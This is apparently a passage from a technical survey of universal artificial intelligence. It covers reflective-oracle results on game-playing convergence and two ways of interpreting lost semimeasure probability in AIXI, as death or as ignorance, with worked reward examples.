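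*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a mixture that dominates a class of strategies and also belongs to that class. This is possible because a program with a reflective oracle can dominate all programs with the same oracle, whereas no computable predictor can dominate all computable predictors. The best response to the mixture is also in the class, because the oracle can compare the values of two actions and choose at random if they are equal. Each player's beliefs therefore give positive probability to the other players' strategies.

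This leads to two convergence results. If the players know the rules of a computable repeated game and choose optimally given their beliefs, then with probability one their behavior eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing each side about half the time. If the players do not know the game, or even that other players exist, Wyeth and colleagues have them use Thompson sampling so that they explore enough. Then, for any ε above zero, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response tends to one. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so these strategies can be too.

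Wyeth and colleagues do not discuss what follows for individual sequences. With the oracle, a program can calculate the forecasts of both the mixture and the source to any precision, so the test used to prove convergence for computable predictors should also work here if its program may use the oracle. The mixture's forecasts would then converge to the source's on every sequence that passes all such tests, but could still fail to converge on a sequence that passes only the ordinary tests.

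The main weakness is that all players must use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, because it can use one oracle for itself and its environment.

### Lost probability as death

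ξ can lose probability, just as M does. After some action, its probabilities for the possible percepts may sum to only 0.9. A predictor can treat the missing tenth as a technical defect, but an agent that calculates expected rewards has to give it some value.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the probability missing from a semimeasure as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that this missing probability has exactly the same effect on AIXI's standard value function as an equal probability of entering a state that gives reward 0 forever.

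Whether the agent chooses death therefore depends on the range of its rewards. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and another leads to certain death. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment chooses to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living gives −0.5 per step and death still gives 0, so the agent chooses death. With a proper measure, the subtraction would not change the agent's choice. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could make an agent destroy itself once it becomes capable enough, but they recognize that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

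With probability one, AIXI's estimate of its immediate risk of death tends to zero for the actions it takes, even if the true risk does not. Suppose the agent faces a one percent risk of death at each step. Its mixture also contains a safe version of the environment, which gives percepts the same relative probabilities but has no risk of death. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favor of the safe version by 1/0.99, so after 500 steps they have grown by a factor of about 152. Only death could count against the safe version, and the agent can never observe its own death. With a constant risk almost no agent survives forever, so here the limit describes only what an agent would come to believe if it did.

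The agent may still believe that other actions are deadly. If it never jumps off a cliff, the hypothesis that jumping is safe and the hypothesis that jumping is deadly predict the same percepts, so their relative weights do not change. Martin and colleagues summarize this by saying that AIXI learns it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal.

### Lost probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that lost probability tends to match a real risk of death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next, because it arises from hypotheses that stop making predictions. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability measures, each distributing the lost probability over possible futures differently. The agent evaluates a policy by its lowest expected reward under any measure in this set.

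If all rewards are nonnegative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst possible future gives a reward of 0 forever. The value is then the same as if the agent had died, so the agent chooses the same actions under both interpretations. Its choices can differ if every possible reward is positive. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but loses half of the remaining probability each time. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 has value 1, and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3 if the lost probability means death. Wyeth and Hutter note that action 2 has a higher value if the lost probability means ignorance, because the worst possible future still gives a reward of 1 at every step. This adds 2/3, for a total of 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2.

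In a computable environment without a real risk of death, the lost probability tends to zero with probability one for the actions the agent takes, so the choice of interpretation eventually stops mattering for them. Along α it does not tend to zero, because a universal mixture loses at least a tiny fixed share of its probability at every 0 in α, as Lattimore and Hutter showed. Suppose an agent sees the bits of α and knows that each comes with a reward of 1. Under the death interpretation, its estimate of the future value is at least this far below the true value at half of all steps, so on-policy convergence fails. The same happens under ignorance if 0 is a possible reward, but if every possible reward is at least 0.9, the shortfall is at most a tenth as large. Neither paper draws this conclusion, and errors this small would rarely change a decision.

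Much larger losses occur on another sequence, which Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane built from strings after which M gives almost no probability to either symbol. Suppose that an agent receives a reward of 1 for each symbol it watches, but can leave at any time for a guaranteed 0.01 per step. When M's probabilities for the two symbols sum to less than two millionths, watching is worth less than two millionths under the death interpretation, so the agent leaves, even though it would have received 1 per step forever by staying. If 0.01 and 1 are the only possible rewards, an agent that interprets the missing probability as ignorance stays, because even the worst possible future gives as much reward as leaving.

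Wyeth and Hutter do not think ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the forecasts. Rescaling would remove the need to interpret lost probability. But Lattimore and Hutter's theorem still applies to rescaled mixtures, so the forecasts of an agent that uses one can still fail to converge along some random sequence.
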